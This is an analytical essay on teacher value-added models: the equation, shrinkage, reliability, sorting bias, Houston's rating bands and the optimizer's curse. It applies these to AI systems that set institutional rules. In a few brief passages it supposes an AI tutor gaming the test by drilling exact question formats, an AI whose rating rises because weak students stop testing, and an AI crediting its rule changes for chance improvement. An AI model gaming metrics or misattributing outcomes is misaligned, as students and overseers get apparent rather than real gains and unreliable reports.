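# What the disputes over teacher value-added models show about AI systems that optimize institutional outcome metrics

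## How test scores became judgments about teachers

A value-added model is a statistical model that estimates a teacher's effect from students' test scores. It predicts what each student would score after a year with an average teacher, compares the prediction with the actual score, and attributes the typical gap to the teacher. The resulting estimate for one teacher over one period is called a value-added score. Economists had used such estimates since the 1970s to study schools. From about 2010, many US states and school districts used them to help decide which teachers to grant tenure, give a raise or dismiss.

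Teachers, unions and statisticians fought over those decisions for years, sometimes in court, and left a detailed record of what happens when an institution acts on a statistical estimate of how well people do their jobs. That record is relevant to AI because an institution that tells an AI system to raise test-score growth, cut waiting times or reduce reoffending relies on a measured number in much the same way, and may give the system far more authority than any school district gave a value-added model.

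### Making the score

In a review of the research, Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, give the standard equation. In simpler letters than theirs, it reads:

A = b₀ + b₁P + b₂X + b₃S + V + e

A is the student's actual score this year, and P is the same student's score last year. X stands for traits the district has on file, such as eligibility for free school lunch, language status and special-education status. S describes the class and the school, often through averages such as the classmates' average earlier score. V is the teacher's effect, which is the same for every student that teacher taught. e covers everything else, such as a cold on test day, a lucky guess or a private tutor. The constant b₀ and the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ come from fitting the equation to all the students in a district or state at once. The weight on last year's score is usually between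 0.6 and 0.8, according to Koedel and colleagues. Some models fix it at 1, so that the equation models the gain in a student's score since last year.

Last year's score is the most important control in a value-added model. It is a rough summary of everything that shaped the student up to then, including ability, family and earlier teachers, so adjusting for it helps isolate what happened this year. But if parents respond to a weak teacher by helping more at home, for example, the model has no data on that help and attributes its effect to the teacher.

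Statisticians commonly find V by first fitting the equation without any teachers in it, then averaging the gaps between actual and predicted scores for each teacher's students. An invented class of five students, who take a test scored from 0 to 100, can serve as an example. Leaving out S for simplicity, assume the first step predicts that each student will score 15 plus 0.7 times last year's score, minus 3 if the student comes from a low-income family.

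| Student | Last year | Low income | Predicted | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | yes | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Ben | 50 | no | 50 | 43 | −7 |
| Carla | 60 | no | 57 | 66 | +9 |
| Dev | 70 | no | 64 | 55 | −9 |
| Ella | 30 | yes | 33 | 43 | +10 |

The gaps add up to 15, so the class average is +3. But the individual gaps run from −9 to +12, and another five students with the same teacher could easily have averaged below zero. Most published scores therefore go through a last step, shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward the average in proportion to its unreliability:

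final score = w × (raw average gap) + (1 − w) × (average for all teachers), where w = T ÷ (T + E)

T is the variance of true effects across teachers, or how much teachers really differ. E is the error variance of this one teacher's estimate, or how much the estimate would vary by chance. The weight w is in effect the estimate's reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between teachers.

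Suppose teachers typically differ from the average by 2 points, so T is 4, and the chance variance for a single student is 100. Averaging over five students divides that variance by five, so E is 20 and w is 4/24, or one sixth. The average teacher's effect is zero by construction, so the raw +3 shrinks to +0.5. If the same +3 came from 25 students, E would be 4, w would be one half, and the final score would be +1.5. Shrinkage keeps small classes from filling both ends of the ranking, but it also introduces bias, because a superb teacher with few students gets a score close to average.

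An alternative to the two-step method estimates the teacher effects and the other weights together, in one step. The choice matters when stronger teachers tend to work with better-off students. Koedel and colleagues explain that the two-step method can then over-correct by attributing some of the teachers' effects to family background, while the one-step method can under-correct because its weights on background may be too small.

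### What to hold against the student's past

The three-point income adjustment in the example is a policy choice as much as a statistical one. Removing only this adjustment raises the predictions for Ana and Ella by 3 points each and lowers the class average from +3 to +1.8. A teacher of poor children therefore has an interest in keeping it, while someone who objects to the state expecting less of poor children has a reason to want it removed.

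The Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) is a proprietary model sold by the software company SAS. SAS's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2023), written for Tennessee, explains that the model makes no direct adjustment for income or demographic group in that state. It relies instead on each student's past scores across several years and subjects, on the theory that if poverty has held a student back every year, those scores already reflect it. Growth counts as "expected" when a group of students keeps its place relative to other test-takers in the state, so a teacher's score can fall because students elsewhere in the state learned more.

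For tests given in consecutive grades, EVAAS treats a student's score as the state average plus the accumulated effects of the student's current and past teachers. It weights each teacher's effect by their share of teaching time, so if two teachers split a child's mathematics instruction 80/20, they split the credit the same way. Through shrinkage, each teacher's estimate starts at average and moves away only as evidence accumulates. Much of the model's remaining complexity comes from handling missing test scores. In an SAS example, ten students gain 5.8 points on average. When two of their earlier scores are removed, two simple ways of computing the gain give 6.9 and 4.6, while the EVAAS method still gives 5.8.

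SAS's *Topics in Value-Added Modeling* (2023), prepared for Michigan, includes a plot of schools in which growth shows little or no relation to the share of economically disadvantaged students. This is some evidence that students' past scores can stand in for family circumstances when schools are compared, but it doesn't show whether a teacher gets a lower score when the principal assigns them the hardest children in the grade. SAS has published its methods but not its program code, which mattered when teachers tried to contest their results.

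### From Tennessee to most of the country

EVAAS began with William Sanders, a statistician who had trained in quantitative genetics and advised agricultural researchers at the University of Tennessee. *Measuring Student Growth in Tennessee* recounts that in the late 1980s he and a colleague, Robert McLean, used students' records over time to estimate the effects of different teachers. Tennessee adopted the approach as TVAAS and reported results for districts from 1993, for schools from 1994 and for individual teachers from 1996. Sanders later joined SAS, which sold the system to other states and to districts such as Houston, where teachers eventually sued.

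For about its first fifteen years, the Tennessee system had little direct effect on personnel decisions. According to the Tennessee Department of Education's *Teacher Evaluation Report* (2026), the state could not use the system's data in a teacher's evaluation until it had three complete years' worth. A 2010 law removed that limit, made yearly evaluations mandatory and required that the results count in employment decisions.

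Much of the push to judge teachers by test scores came from how little the old evaluations distinguished between them. Most districts paid teachers by years of service and academic degrees, and teachers traditionally earned tenure after three years. Tennessee's Career Ladder, a merit pay program begun in 1984, ended up rewarding almost everyone. In 2009 *The Widget Effect*, a report by the nonprofit The New Teacher Project (now TNTP), found that such uniformity was normal. It covered 12 districts in four states and surveyed about 15,000 teachers and 1,300 administrators. In districts that rated teachers simply satisfactory or unsatisfactory, more than 99 percent were rated satisfactory. Scales with more levels distinguished between teachers little better, with 94 percent receiving one of the top two ratings.

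Reformers compared those ratings with research on value-added scores, which showed large differences between teachers. Studies that Koedel and colleagues review also linked teachers' high scores to their students' later wages and college attendance. If both findings were right, schools were overlooking differences between teachers that affected children for decades. A measure computed from test results also seemed to offer a way around principals' reluctance to give colleagues bad ratings.

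The federal government then offered states money to adopt the idea. The U.S. Department of Education's *Race to the Top Program Executive Summary* (2009) announced a competition among states for $4.35 billion. States with legal barriers to linking student test data to teachers for evaluation could not enter. Improving the effectiveness of teachers and principals "based on performance" was worth 58 of the 500 points, the second-largest item on the scoresheet. Tennessee won about $500 million.

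In 2011, the Department added a second incentive. The No Child Left Behind Act required every student to reach grade level in reading and mathematics by 2014, an impossible target, and the Department offered relief to states that agreed to tie teacher evaluation to student results. Most accepted. Education Week (2017) reports that the number of states using student growth in evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 at the end of 2015. These figures come from the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a policy group that favors such evaluations. The count includes looser measures of growth, such as progress toward goals that a school sets for its own students, so it overstates how many states used value-added models.

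The stakes varied as much as the measures. In 2015, growth was the key factor in evaluations in 16 states, and a rating of "ineffective" could make a teacher eligible for dismissal in 28 (Education Week, *Teaching Profession News in Brief*, 2015). In Tennessee, for teachers with their own growth scores, growth made up 35 percent of the overall rating, other measures of student achievement 15 percent and classroom observation 50 percent. Since 2022, achievement has counted for 25 percent and observation for 40. To earn tenure there, a teacher must now reach one of the top two of five levels in each of the last two years of a five-year probation. Ratings must also be a factor in promotion, pay, retention and termination, but no district has to let state test data alone decide any of these. A district may let a teacher with a high growth score use it as the entire rating if that helps the teacher.

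Federal pressure ended in December 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which dropped the demand for evaluations based in significant part on test scores (Sawchuk, 2016, *ESSA Loosens Reins on Teacher Evaluations, Qualifications*). The law also barred the education secretary from prescribing any measure of teacher effectiveness as a condition of approving a state's plan (Education Week, 2017). States then began to drop their own requirements. Thirty still required evaluations to include student growth in 2022, according to NCTQ's *As Student Test Scores Show Steep Declines and Widening Opportunity Gaps* (2022).

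The policy shrank but did not disappear. *The Lasting Benefits of Tougher Tenure Rules* (Taylor, 2026) notes that 22 states considered teacher performance in tenure decisions by 2020 and that 23 tied at least some pay to it by 2022. SAS still computes growth results for individual teachers in Texas (Texas Education Agency, *Texas VAM*) and supplies a model for a merit award in Utah (SAS, *Methodology Overview*).

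The new systems also changed final ratings less than reformers had hoped. In *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, Kraft and Gilmour (2017) gathered ratings from 24 states that had overhauled their evaluations and found that in the vast majority, fewer than 1 percent of teachers were still rated unsatisfactory. The share rated below "proficient" ranged from 0.7 to 28.7 percent across states. In Tennessee in 2024, more than three quarters of teachers reached the top two levels overall, but only 39 percent did so on growth, which suggests that the leniency lies outside the growth score. When principals give nearly everyone a good observation score, differences in final ratings depend more on the growth score than its official percentage implies.

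### Effectiveness and its stand-in

Social scientists would call a teacher's effectiveness a construct, an idea that people care about but can only infer from things they can observe. EVAAS, which Jacobs and Wallach (2021) use as an example in *Measurement and Fairness*, infers effectiveness from changes in test scores. Those changes are a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for a goal that is not measured directly.

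Jacobs and Wallach describe the assumptions needed to infer a teacher's effectiveness from test scores. The largest is that test scores capture effectiveness completely. EVAAS also assumes that a student's score is the sum of the state average, the effects of the student's current and past teachers, and random error. A teacher who keeps a discouraged fifteen-year-old from dropping out may be doing the most valuable work in the school, but the model doesn't count that work unless it changes test scores.

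Many teachers are rated on scores even less connected to their own work. Tennessee has no standardized test for much of what its schools teach, so teachers without individual growth scores receive one computed for a whole school or district. A librarian's rating can rise or fall with the math results of children the librarian has barely met.

Better prediction does not close the gap between a measure and what it is meant to represent. Jacobs and Wallach draw a parallel with software that hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra care. Many of these programs use predicted cost as a measure of need. But Black patients had often received less care than equally sick white patients, so their past costs were lower. A program could predict costs accurately and still pass over patients who needed help.

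A proxy can still be useful despite these problems. Koedel and colleagues accept that common value-added models don't meet the strict conditions for interpreting their estimates as parts of a full theory of learning. They reply that such a model may still sort teachers fairly well, and that only evidence can show whether it does. That seems right, but whether a score is good enough also depends on how the district uses it. A score that is good enough for deciding which classroom the principal should visit next may not be good enough for dismissing a teacher.

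### How much authority the software holds

EVAAS only produces scores. Tennessee's legislature and State Board of Education chose the 35 percent weight, the five levels and the tenure threshold, and school districts decide which teachers to keep. An outcome-optimizing AI system, meaning one that chooses or changes an institution's rules to improve a measured outcome, would take over some of those choices. A district could give such a system the goal of raising average test growth and let it vary the weight on growth, the size of bonuses and the cutoff for dismissal. The system would try a setting, observe the next year's results and adjust.

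Software can have different amounts of authority. Some tools only report a score and leave people to decide what it means. COMPAS, for example, rates criminal defendants from one to ten on their risk of being arrested again. Other tools recommend an action, such as enrolling these patients in a care program or not renewing the contracts of these eleven teachers. A person can still refuse, though a principal who approves every list has in effect handed over the decision. A tool that sets the rule determines what the list is for and how long it is. It might set the dismissal cutoff at the bottom 5 percent instead of the bottom 3, or require only one year of data.

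Software can automate a rule without setting it. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system calculated each claimant's income over one-month periods. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. The software applied the rule, but people had written it and could find and change the faulty line. When a system revises its own rules every few months to meet a target, there may be no such line, and the official who has to explain a decision may not know which version of the rule produced it.

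An AI system can also be in either the district's position or the teachers'. In the district's position, it makes decisions using other people's scores and inherits the errors in them, including random error and any bias from how schools assign students to classes. It also faces gaming by people whose jobs depend on the scores, who raise the measured outcome without a matching gain in the goal. The evidence from schools applies fairly directly here because people are still being judged.

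In the judged role, the AI is evaluated by test scores, as the teacher was. This happens when developers train a tutoring program to raise scores, or when a district renews the program's contract only if scores rise. The AI itself may then game the test, for instance by drilling students on the exact question formats the state uses. The comparison with teachers is looser in this case, because a teacher under pressure to raise scores is also restrained by professional norms, colleagues and the risk of losing a license. Experiments on AI systems are needed to determine how far they have comparable restraints.

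An AI system can judge teachers by student test scores while being judged by those scores itself. For example, an AI might set a district's rules for evaluating teachers and act on their scores, while the school board judges the AI by the district's average growth. The AI's rating would rise whenever that average rose, whether because students had learned more or because the weakest students had stopped taking the test.

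## How much chance is in one teacher's score

A teacher who teaches the same way two years in a row will usually get two different value-added scores, because the students and test questions change, and a stomach bug may go round the class just before one year's exam. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *Volatility in School Test Scores*, described this instability as an under-appreciated weakness of school accountability, at a time when California was planning bonuses of up to $25,000 for teachers in the schools with the largest gains. Chance affects a teacher's score more than a school's, because a school can average over hundreds of students, while a fourth-grade teacher may have about twenty.

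### Where the chance comes from

The most familiar source of chance in a teacher's score is the small number of students. In the shrinkage example above, the chance variance for one student was 100. For a class of 25, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance part of a score, is the square root of 100/25, or 2 points. Chance then moves the score about as much as real differences between teachers do. For a class of 11, the standard error is about 3 points, and chance moves the score more than those differences do.

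Teachers do get scores based on classes that small. When New York City released its teacher ratings in 2012, the *New York Post* called a sixth-grade teacher in Queens the city's worst. According to ASCD's *Use Caution with Value-Added Measures* (2012), a column in an educators' magazine, her score came from the 11 students who took the mathematics test, one more than the minimum for a rating. Some of them had been in her class for only a few months. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank critical of the scores, points out in a brief that students in schools serving poor neighborhoods move more often, which makes small samples there even less representative.

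The tests add error of their own. A few dozen questions cover only part of what a student knows, and because the model also uses last year's test, this error enters the calculation twice. Researchers can see the effect by comparing the same teachers' scores on two tests of the same subject. In a Houston comparison that Koedel and colleagues review, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.59 in mathematics and 0.50 in reading. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones.) A study elsewhere found a correlation of 0.55 between teachers' scores on different tests and attributed most of the disagreement to measurement error rather than differences in content.

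Other errors come from events that affect a whole class at once, such as a fire alarm during the exam or one very disruptive child. A larger class averages out individual students' lucky guesses, but not these events, because they affect everyone in the room. Only more classes, which for most elementary teachers means more years, can average them out.

### Estimating reliability from two years

Nobody can observe a teacher's true effect, so nobody can measure the chance in a score directly. Statisticians compare two years instead. Call a teacher's scores V + e₁ and V + e₂, where V is the lasting effect and e₁ and e₂ are each year's luck. If one year's luck has nothing to do with the next year's, or with V, then only V can make the two scores move together. The correlation between them, across all teachers, works out as:

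correlation = variance of V ÷ (variance of V + variance of e)

This is the score's reliability, and it is the same fraction as the shrinkage weight w.

The correlation can understate how much of this year's score reflects this year's teaching, because teachers have better and worse years and counting those changes as noise makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high. If a principal gives the same teacher the hardest students every year, the resulting error repeats and looks like a lasting effect of the teacher. This problem, called bias from sorting, can make a score unfair even when it is very stable.

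*Evaluating Teachers* (Glazerman, Loeb and colleagues, 2010), a defense of value-added scores published by the Brookings Institution, reports year-to-year correlations between 0.20 and 0.60 across studies, with most between 0.30 and 0.40. Much of the spread comes from the choice of model. Koedel and colleagues report 0.47 to 0.64 for models that compare teachers across a whole district or state, and 0.18 to 0.33 for models that adjust for the school and so compare teachers within the same school. This adjustment may remove unfair differences between schools, but it leaves less real variation to measure.

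At a year-to-year correlation of 0.35, according to Glazerman and colleagues, only about a third of the teachers in the top quarter one year will be there the next, and 10 percent of those in the bottom quarter will move into the top quarter. If scores follow a bell curve, the figures are about 40 and 12 percent. Either way, if a district rewards its top quarter every year, most of the teachers it rewards will not have been rewarded the year before.

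Critics often quote a much lower number. The Economic Policy Institute brief, as cited by Glazerman and colleagues, noted that one year's ratings predict only 4 to 16 percent of the variation in the next year's. Those percentages are the squares of correlations of 0.2 and 0.4. They measure how well one noisy score predicts another, which a district rarely needs to know. For a tenure decision, the district needs to know how well this year's score predicts a teacher's performance over a whole career. Koedel and colleagues stress that one year's score correlates more strongly with career performance than with the next year's score. If a teacher's true effect stays constant, the correlation with career performance is the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.35 gives a correlation of about 0.59.

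Averaging several years of scores also makes them more reliable. If one year's reliability is r, the reliability of k years together is kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). For example, if r is 0.35, the reliability of a three-year average is 0.62. But Koedel and colleagues report that in practice, using more than three years adds little to predictions of future performance, partly because teachers change and old results go out of date.

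Even with three years of data, a district would misjudge many teachers. Schochet and Chiang calculated how often a district would err when comparing teachers with the average, first in a 2010 report for the U.S. Department of Education and then in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance* (2013). They counted it as an error to single out a teacher who is really average or to overlook one who really differs, and they put the rate at about 35 percent with one year of data and 25 percent with three. Across all teachers, including the many who are nowhere near the dividing line, the rates were 20 and 10 percent.

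### Teacher "effects" on height

One way to check a value-added model is to apply it to an outcome that teachers can't influence. In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) did this with records of more than 360,000 fourth- and fifth-graders in New York City, whose schools measured their height every year as part of a fitness program. They fitted the usual kind of model to this year's height instead of this year's test score, with last year's height as the main control.

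Teachers appeared to have large effects on students' height. Having a fourth-grade teacher one standard deviation "better" than average was associated with a gain of 0.22 standard deviations in height, or about two-thirds of an inch. For test scores, the corresponding gains were 0.29 in mathematics and 0.26 in English. These estimates already included shrinkage.

To find the cause, Bitler and colleagues used a computer to reassign students to teachers at random 499 times, refitting the model each time. The typical "effect" on height fell to about 0.05, so chance differences between small groups of students could explain only part of the result. They also found little sign that schools grouped children by height. About 10 percent of schools showed such grouping, compared with more than 60 percent for earlier mathematics scores.

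The most informative check compared each teacher's estimated effects from one year to the next. The correlation was between 0.44 and 0.59 for mathematics but close to zero or slightly negative for height. Something had made whole classes look taller or shorter for a single year, and the model counted this as the teacher's effect. A similar pattern appeared in a national sample of young children measured by trained staff, which makes careless measuring a less likely explanation.

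A model can allow for such one-year events if it has several years of data. The shrinkage weight then gets an extra term:

w = T ÷ (T + C + E)

As before, T is the variance of true effects and E is the error variance from individual students. C is the variance of one-off classroom events. In the running example, T was 4 and a class of 25 gave an E of 4, so the weight was one half. If C is also 4, the weight falls to one third. A very large class would reduce E to nearly zero, but with C at 4 the weight still could not rise above one half.

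When Bitler and colleagues used models of this kind, the height effects fell to zero or to no more than chance would produce. The effects on test scores shrank but did not disappear. This is fairly reassuring for research on teachers, because lasting differences in mathematics and English remain even in models that find no height effects beyond chance. It is less so for annual ratings, because districts seldom use these models. This is partly because districts want a score that responds to this year's work, but nobody can tell from one year of data whether a class did well because of its teacher's work that year or because of luck.

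### The statisticians' statement

In its April 2014 *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment*, the American Statistical Association, the country's main professional body for statisticians, warned that the scores have large standard errors even with several years of data, which makes rankings unstable. It said that anyone reporting a score should also report its precision. It added that more years of data don't help when a model systematically undervalues teachers who work with certain kinds of students.

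The statement's best-known figure is that teachers account for 1 to 14 percent of the variation in students' test scores. This figure refers to the scores of individual students, so it does not mean, as people sometimes assume, that teachers' value-added scores are 86 to 99 percent noise. In the running example, teachers account for 4 points of variance out of 104, or just under 4 percent, yet the average over 25 students has a reliability of one half if no classroom events disturb it. The association also cautioned that the figure does not mean teachers have little effect.

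Newspapers reported the statement as a blow to value-added models. SAS objected in *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) that the statisticians had asked for rigor and that its own models largely followed their recommendations. SAS had an obvious interest in that reading, but the statement does say it neither promotes nor condemns specific uses. The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2015) followed with its own statement on the models' scientific and technical limitations.

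### Houston's five ratings

Houston's school district accounted for the precision of each teacher's EVAAS score by dividing the score by its standard error and sorting the result into five bands, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). For example, a score of −3 with a standard error of 2 gives −1.5, which falls in the "below" band.

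This is better than ranking the raw scores, because a teacher with few students needs a more extreme score to leave the middle band. But chance still moves many teachers from one band to another. For a teacher who is exactly average, the ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so a normal distribution table gives the share of such teachers who would land in each band. The last column gives the shares for teachers whose true effect is one standard error below average.

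| Rating | Score ÷ standard error | Of 1,000 exactly average teachers | Of 1,000 teachers truly one standard error below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above | 2 or more | 23 | 1 |
| Above | 1 to 2 | 136 | 21 |
| No detectable difference | −1 to 1 | 683 | 477 |
| Below | −2 to −1 | 136 | 341 |
| Well below | under −2 | 23 | 159 |

In a single year, 159 of 1,000 exactly average teachers land in one of the two lowest bands. Over three years, about 40 percent of them will land there at least once if each year's luck is independent. Nearly half of the weaker teachers in the last column get the middle rating. These figures assume that the standard error covers every source of chance. If it left out classroom events that doubled the variance due to chance, the lowest band would contain 79 of the 1,000 average teachers instead of 23.

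The bands also depend on how many students a teacher has, so a rating reflects the strength of the evidence as well as the quality of the teaching. Suppose two teachers are both truly 2 points below average. One has 25 students and a standard error of 2 points, and the other has 100 students and a standard error of 1 point. The first has a 16 percent chance of a "well below" rating, and the second has a 50 percent chance.

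Sharp cutoffs make small differences look large. An expert for the Houston teachers noted that a ratio of −2.01 is not meaningfully different from −1.99, but the two fall in different bands. The school board used the −2 line to define which teachers were ineffective and should leave, and teachers later challenged that policy in court.

### Why a noisy score can still be worth using

Defenders of value-added models knew most of this. Glazerman and colleagues replied that critics were attacking a system nobody should build, one that ranks teachers on a single year of scores and acts on the ranking. They said a sensible district would use several years of scores, report the uncertainty and add other evidence. Washington, DC, whose system critics often cite, did add other evidence. A Mathematica researcher who had built the district's model pointed out that only about 20 percent of teachers had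 value-added scores, that the scores made up 50 percent of those teachers' evaluations at first and 35 percent later, and that ratings by outside classroom observers provided a check.

Glazerman and colleagues' more important argument is about which errors people count. The old systems almost never gave a good teacher a bad rating, but they repeatedly kept weak teachers, which harmed those teachers' students. Raising the bar for tenure reduces that error but denies tenure to more good teachers. They argue that students may be better off even if the number of good teachers denied tenure becomes fairly high, although they concede that a district that dismisses many new teachers could run out of applicants.

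They also compare the scores with measures that other institutions already accept. The correlation between SAT scores and first-year college grades is about 0.35, and selective colleges rely on the SAT anyway because few predictors are better. Koedel and colleagues add that performance measures for salespeople, securities analysts and baseball players are about as unstable as teachers' scores. The SAT comparison slightly favors value-added models, because colleges see grades only for the students they admit, which lowers the SAT's correlation. Dismissal can also do more harm than a college rejection, since it may end a teacher's career, while a rejected applicant can usually attend another college.

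Still, the judgments that would replace a noisy score are usually noisy too. In studies that Koedel and colleagues review, principals' ratings correlated with value-added scores at roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and classroom observations in mathematics at only 0.16 to 0.26. Observers may disagree with the scores partly because they notice good teaching that tests miss, but some of the disagreement is surely error in the observations.

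Suppose a district has 1,000 new teachers, the reliability of the score is 0.4, and true effects again have a standard deviation of 2 points. The district refuses tenure to the 200 teachers with the lowest scores. Their scores average about 4.4 points below the mean, and their true effects average 40 percent of that, or about 1.8 points below. Replacing them with average teachers would therefore help students, as the defenders say. Koedel and colleagues report that studies which allow for noise in the scores consistently find higher student achievement when districts use the scores than when they ignore them.

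But about 28 of the 200 are better than the average teacher, and the scores can't show which ones. The uncertainty about the group's average true effect is only about 0.1 points, because 200 people's luck mostly cancels out. For one teacher who scored 4.4 points below the mean, the uncertainty is about 1.5 points, and a reasonable range for the true effect runs from nearly 5 points below average to more than 1 point above. This teacher has roughly a one-in-eight chance of being above average.

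Averaging over many teachers reduces the effect of chance, which is why the American Statistical Association was more comfortable comparing the average scores of teachers from different training programs than comparing individual teachers. A district that wants to dismiss one teacher can't rely on such an average. It needs more evidence about that teacher, however the policy affects students overall.

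### Choosing the policy that looks best

The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that sets a district's rules, with policies in place of teachers. Suppose the system tries 100 settings for bonuses, evaluation weights and dismissal cutoffs, each in a different group of schools, and keeps the one with the highest test growth. Assume the results follow a bell curve and have a reliability of 0.4.

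The best of 100 such results will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. On average, only 40 percent of that lead is real, so the winner's expected true advantage is about 1.0 on the same scale. The other 1.5 is luck and won't carry over to the next year. The top policy is usually both good and lucky, so choosing the top result also selects for luck. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even when the measurements are unbiased and nobody games them.

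| Policies tried | Winner's apparent advantage | Expected true advantage | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Each additional candidate is another chance to find a very good policy and another chance to draw an unusually lucky year. Luck varies more than quality here, so it contributes more to the highest score. Wider search still finds better policies in this example, so the table is not an argument against it. But the district may believe the second column and, for example, close a tutoring program to pay for a gain of 3.2 when it can expect only 1.3. The overestimate grows if the system tries 1,000 slight variations on a single policy. They may hardly differ in quality, and at a reliability of 0.1 the winner would still look 3.2 better, though its expected true advantage would be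 only 0.3.

The system can correct its forecast by shrinkage, which means multiplying every result by its reliability before comparing them. It will then predict an advantage of 1.0 for the policy with the best result out of 100, which is what the district will get on average. When all the results are equally noisy, shrinkage changes the predicted advantages but not which policy ranks first.

Shrinkage can also change which option looks best when some results are noisier than others. Say one policy appears to raise scores by 5 points in a trial in 5 schools, with a reliability of 0.2, and another appears to raise them by 3 points in a trial in 50 schools, with a reliability of 0.7. Shrinkage reduces the first estimate to 1 point and the second to 2.1. Without shrinkage, picking the policy with the highest estimate tends to favor the smallest trials.

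The correction works only if the system has the right figure for reliability, and the height study shows that this figure can be wrong. A system that treats each student as independent evidence, and ignores events that affect a whole school for a year, will overestimate reliability and shrink its estimates too little. A safer check is to run the winning policy for another year and judge it only on the new results, since the luck that helped it win won't carry over.

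A system that adjusts its rules every year may not wait long enough to distinguish random variation from real change. The American Statistical Association warned that responding to random variation as if it were real can make a system more variable. It can also make useless changes look successful. At a reliability of 0.4, schools that score 1.5 standard deviations below average one year will typically be only 0.6 below the next, even if nobody does anything. An AI that had just rewritten the rules for those schools could easily attribute the improvement to the new rules.

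## Whether the scores measure teachers or their students

Averaging several years of scores reduces the effect of luck, but not the bias against a teacher who gets the students who are hardest to teach every year. Economists call the cause nonrandom sorting, which means that schools assign students to teachers in ways related to how much the students would have learned with any teacher.

Schools have many reasons to sort students among teachers, as the economist Jesse Rothstein explains in *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation* (Rothstein, 2009). A principal may send struggling readers to the best reading teacher, or split up children who cause trouble together. Some principals reward a favored teacher with an easy class and give disruptive students to a teacher they hope will leave. Parents also lobby for particular teachers.

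A value-added model can correct for how schools sort students into classes by last year's score and by the traits in the district's files. The dispute is about sorting based on information the model doesn't have, such as a principal's knowledge that a child's parents are divorcing.

### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade learning

A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what students learned in fourth grade. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, Rothstein (2010) used this fact as a falsification test for standard value-added models. He added students' future teachers to the models and found that, in North Carolina records, those teachers appeared to have large effects on the students' past gains. *Does Student Sorting Invalidate Value-Added Models of Teacher Effectiveness?* (Koedel and Betts, 2009) puts these false effects at about half the size of those estimated for the students'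 actual fourth-grade teachers.

Unusually good and bad years tend not to repeat. Rothstein calculated that a North Carolina student whose fourth-grade gain was one standard deviation above average could expect a fifth-grade gain about 0.4 standard deviations below average. A teacher who receives a class of last year's biggest gainers can therefore look bad through no fault of their own, while a colleague whose students had a poor year before gets credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

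One possible remedy is to compare each student's progress with the same student's progress in other years. This removes the influence of student traits that stay the same, such as a talent for math. But it doesn't work if principals also consider how the last year went when they assign students to teachers, and Rothstein's results suggested that they do.

Koedel and Betts repeated the test in San Diego and also found false effects. They then tried three richer models, first with all fifth-grade teachers who had enough students and then with only those who taught in every year of the data. The table shows the typical size of the fifth-grade teachers' "effect" on fourth-grade scores, adjusted for chance and measured in standard deviations of student scores.

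| What the model adjusts for | All future teachers | Only those teaching every year |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's score and student traits | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| The same, plus differences between schools | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus each student's own fixed traits | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The false effects disappeared only with the most detailed model and three years of data for every future teacher. The effects came back when Koedel and Betts removed any one of the three years. They favor the explanation that much of the sorting is temporary. A teacher who gets the difficult children one year may get an easier class the next, so the errors partly cancel.

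The remedy requires a lot of data. The most detailed model needs three consecutive test scores per student, which cut the San Diego sample from 30,354 students to 15,592 and removed many of those who move often. The remedy also needs several years of classes per teacher. Koedel and Betts concluded that a new teacher's first year or two may be too little to judge by, which is a problem for a district that has to decide on tenure after three years. Averaging across years also doesn't work everywhere. Rothstein found that North Carolina teachers who got students with high potential gains one year tended to get them again the next.

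The falsification test can also reject a sound model, as Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012) showed with theory and simulations in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*. Suppose a principal fills the fifth-grade classes strictly by fourth-grade score. The teacher of the top class will then "predict" large fourth-grade gains, because students with high scores have often just had a good year. But the model adjusts for fourth-grade scores, the only basis for the sorting, so its estimate of that teacher's effect may be unbiased. A later version of the study, *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, reports large false effects even when students are randomly assigned to classrooms.

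The test therefore detects sorting but doesn't show how much harm the sorting does. Koedel and Betts add that the innocent explanation holds only if last year's score captures everything about how ready a student is to learn. They doubt it does because students' earlier teachers still help predict their results after the model adjusts for that score.

### What happens when a teacher moves

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, tried to measure the bias more directly. They had New York City records covering more than 2.5 million students and 18 million tests, and they made use of teachers' frequent moves between grades or schools.

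Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size, and one teacher is replaced by another whose value-added score is 0.3 higher. If the scores are right, the grade's average test score should rise by 0.3 ÷ 3, or 0.1. If the new teacher's score was high because she had easy students at her old school, the average should rise by less. Using the whole grade's average avoids the effect of sorting between classrooms, because moving a difficult child from one fourth-grade class to another doesn't change which students are in the grade.

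Chetty and colleagues made this comparison across tens of thousands of combinations of school, grade, subject and year. They estimated each teacher's score without using the two years under comparison, so that one lucky class could not raise both the prediction and the result. They then calculated how far average test scores changed for each point of predicted change:

forecast bias = 1 − (actual change ÷ predicted change)

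The ratio was 0.974, with a standard error of 0.033. Forecast bias was therefore 2.6 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The upper bound of its 95 percent confidence interval was 9.1 percent.

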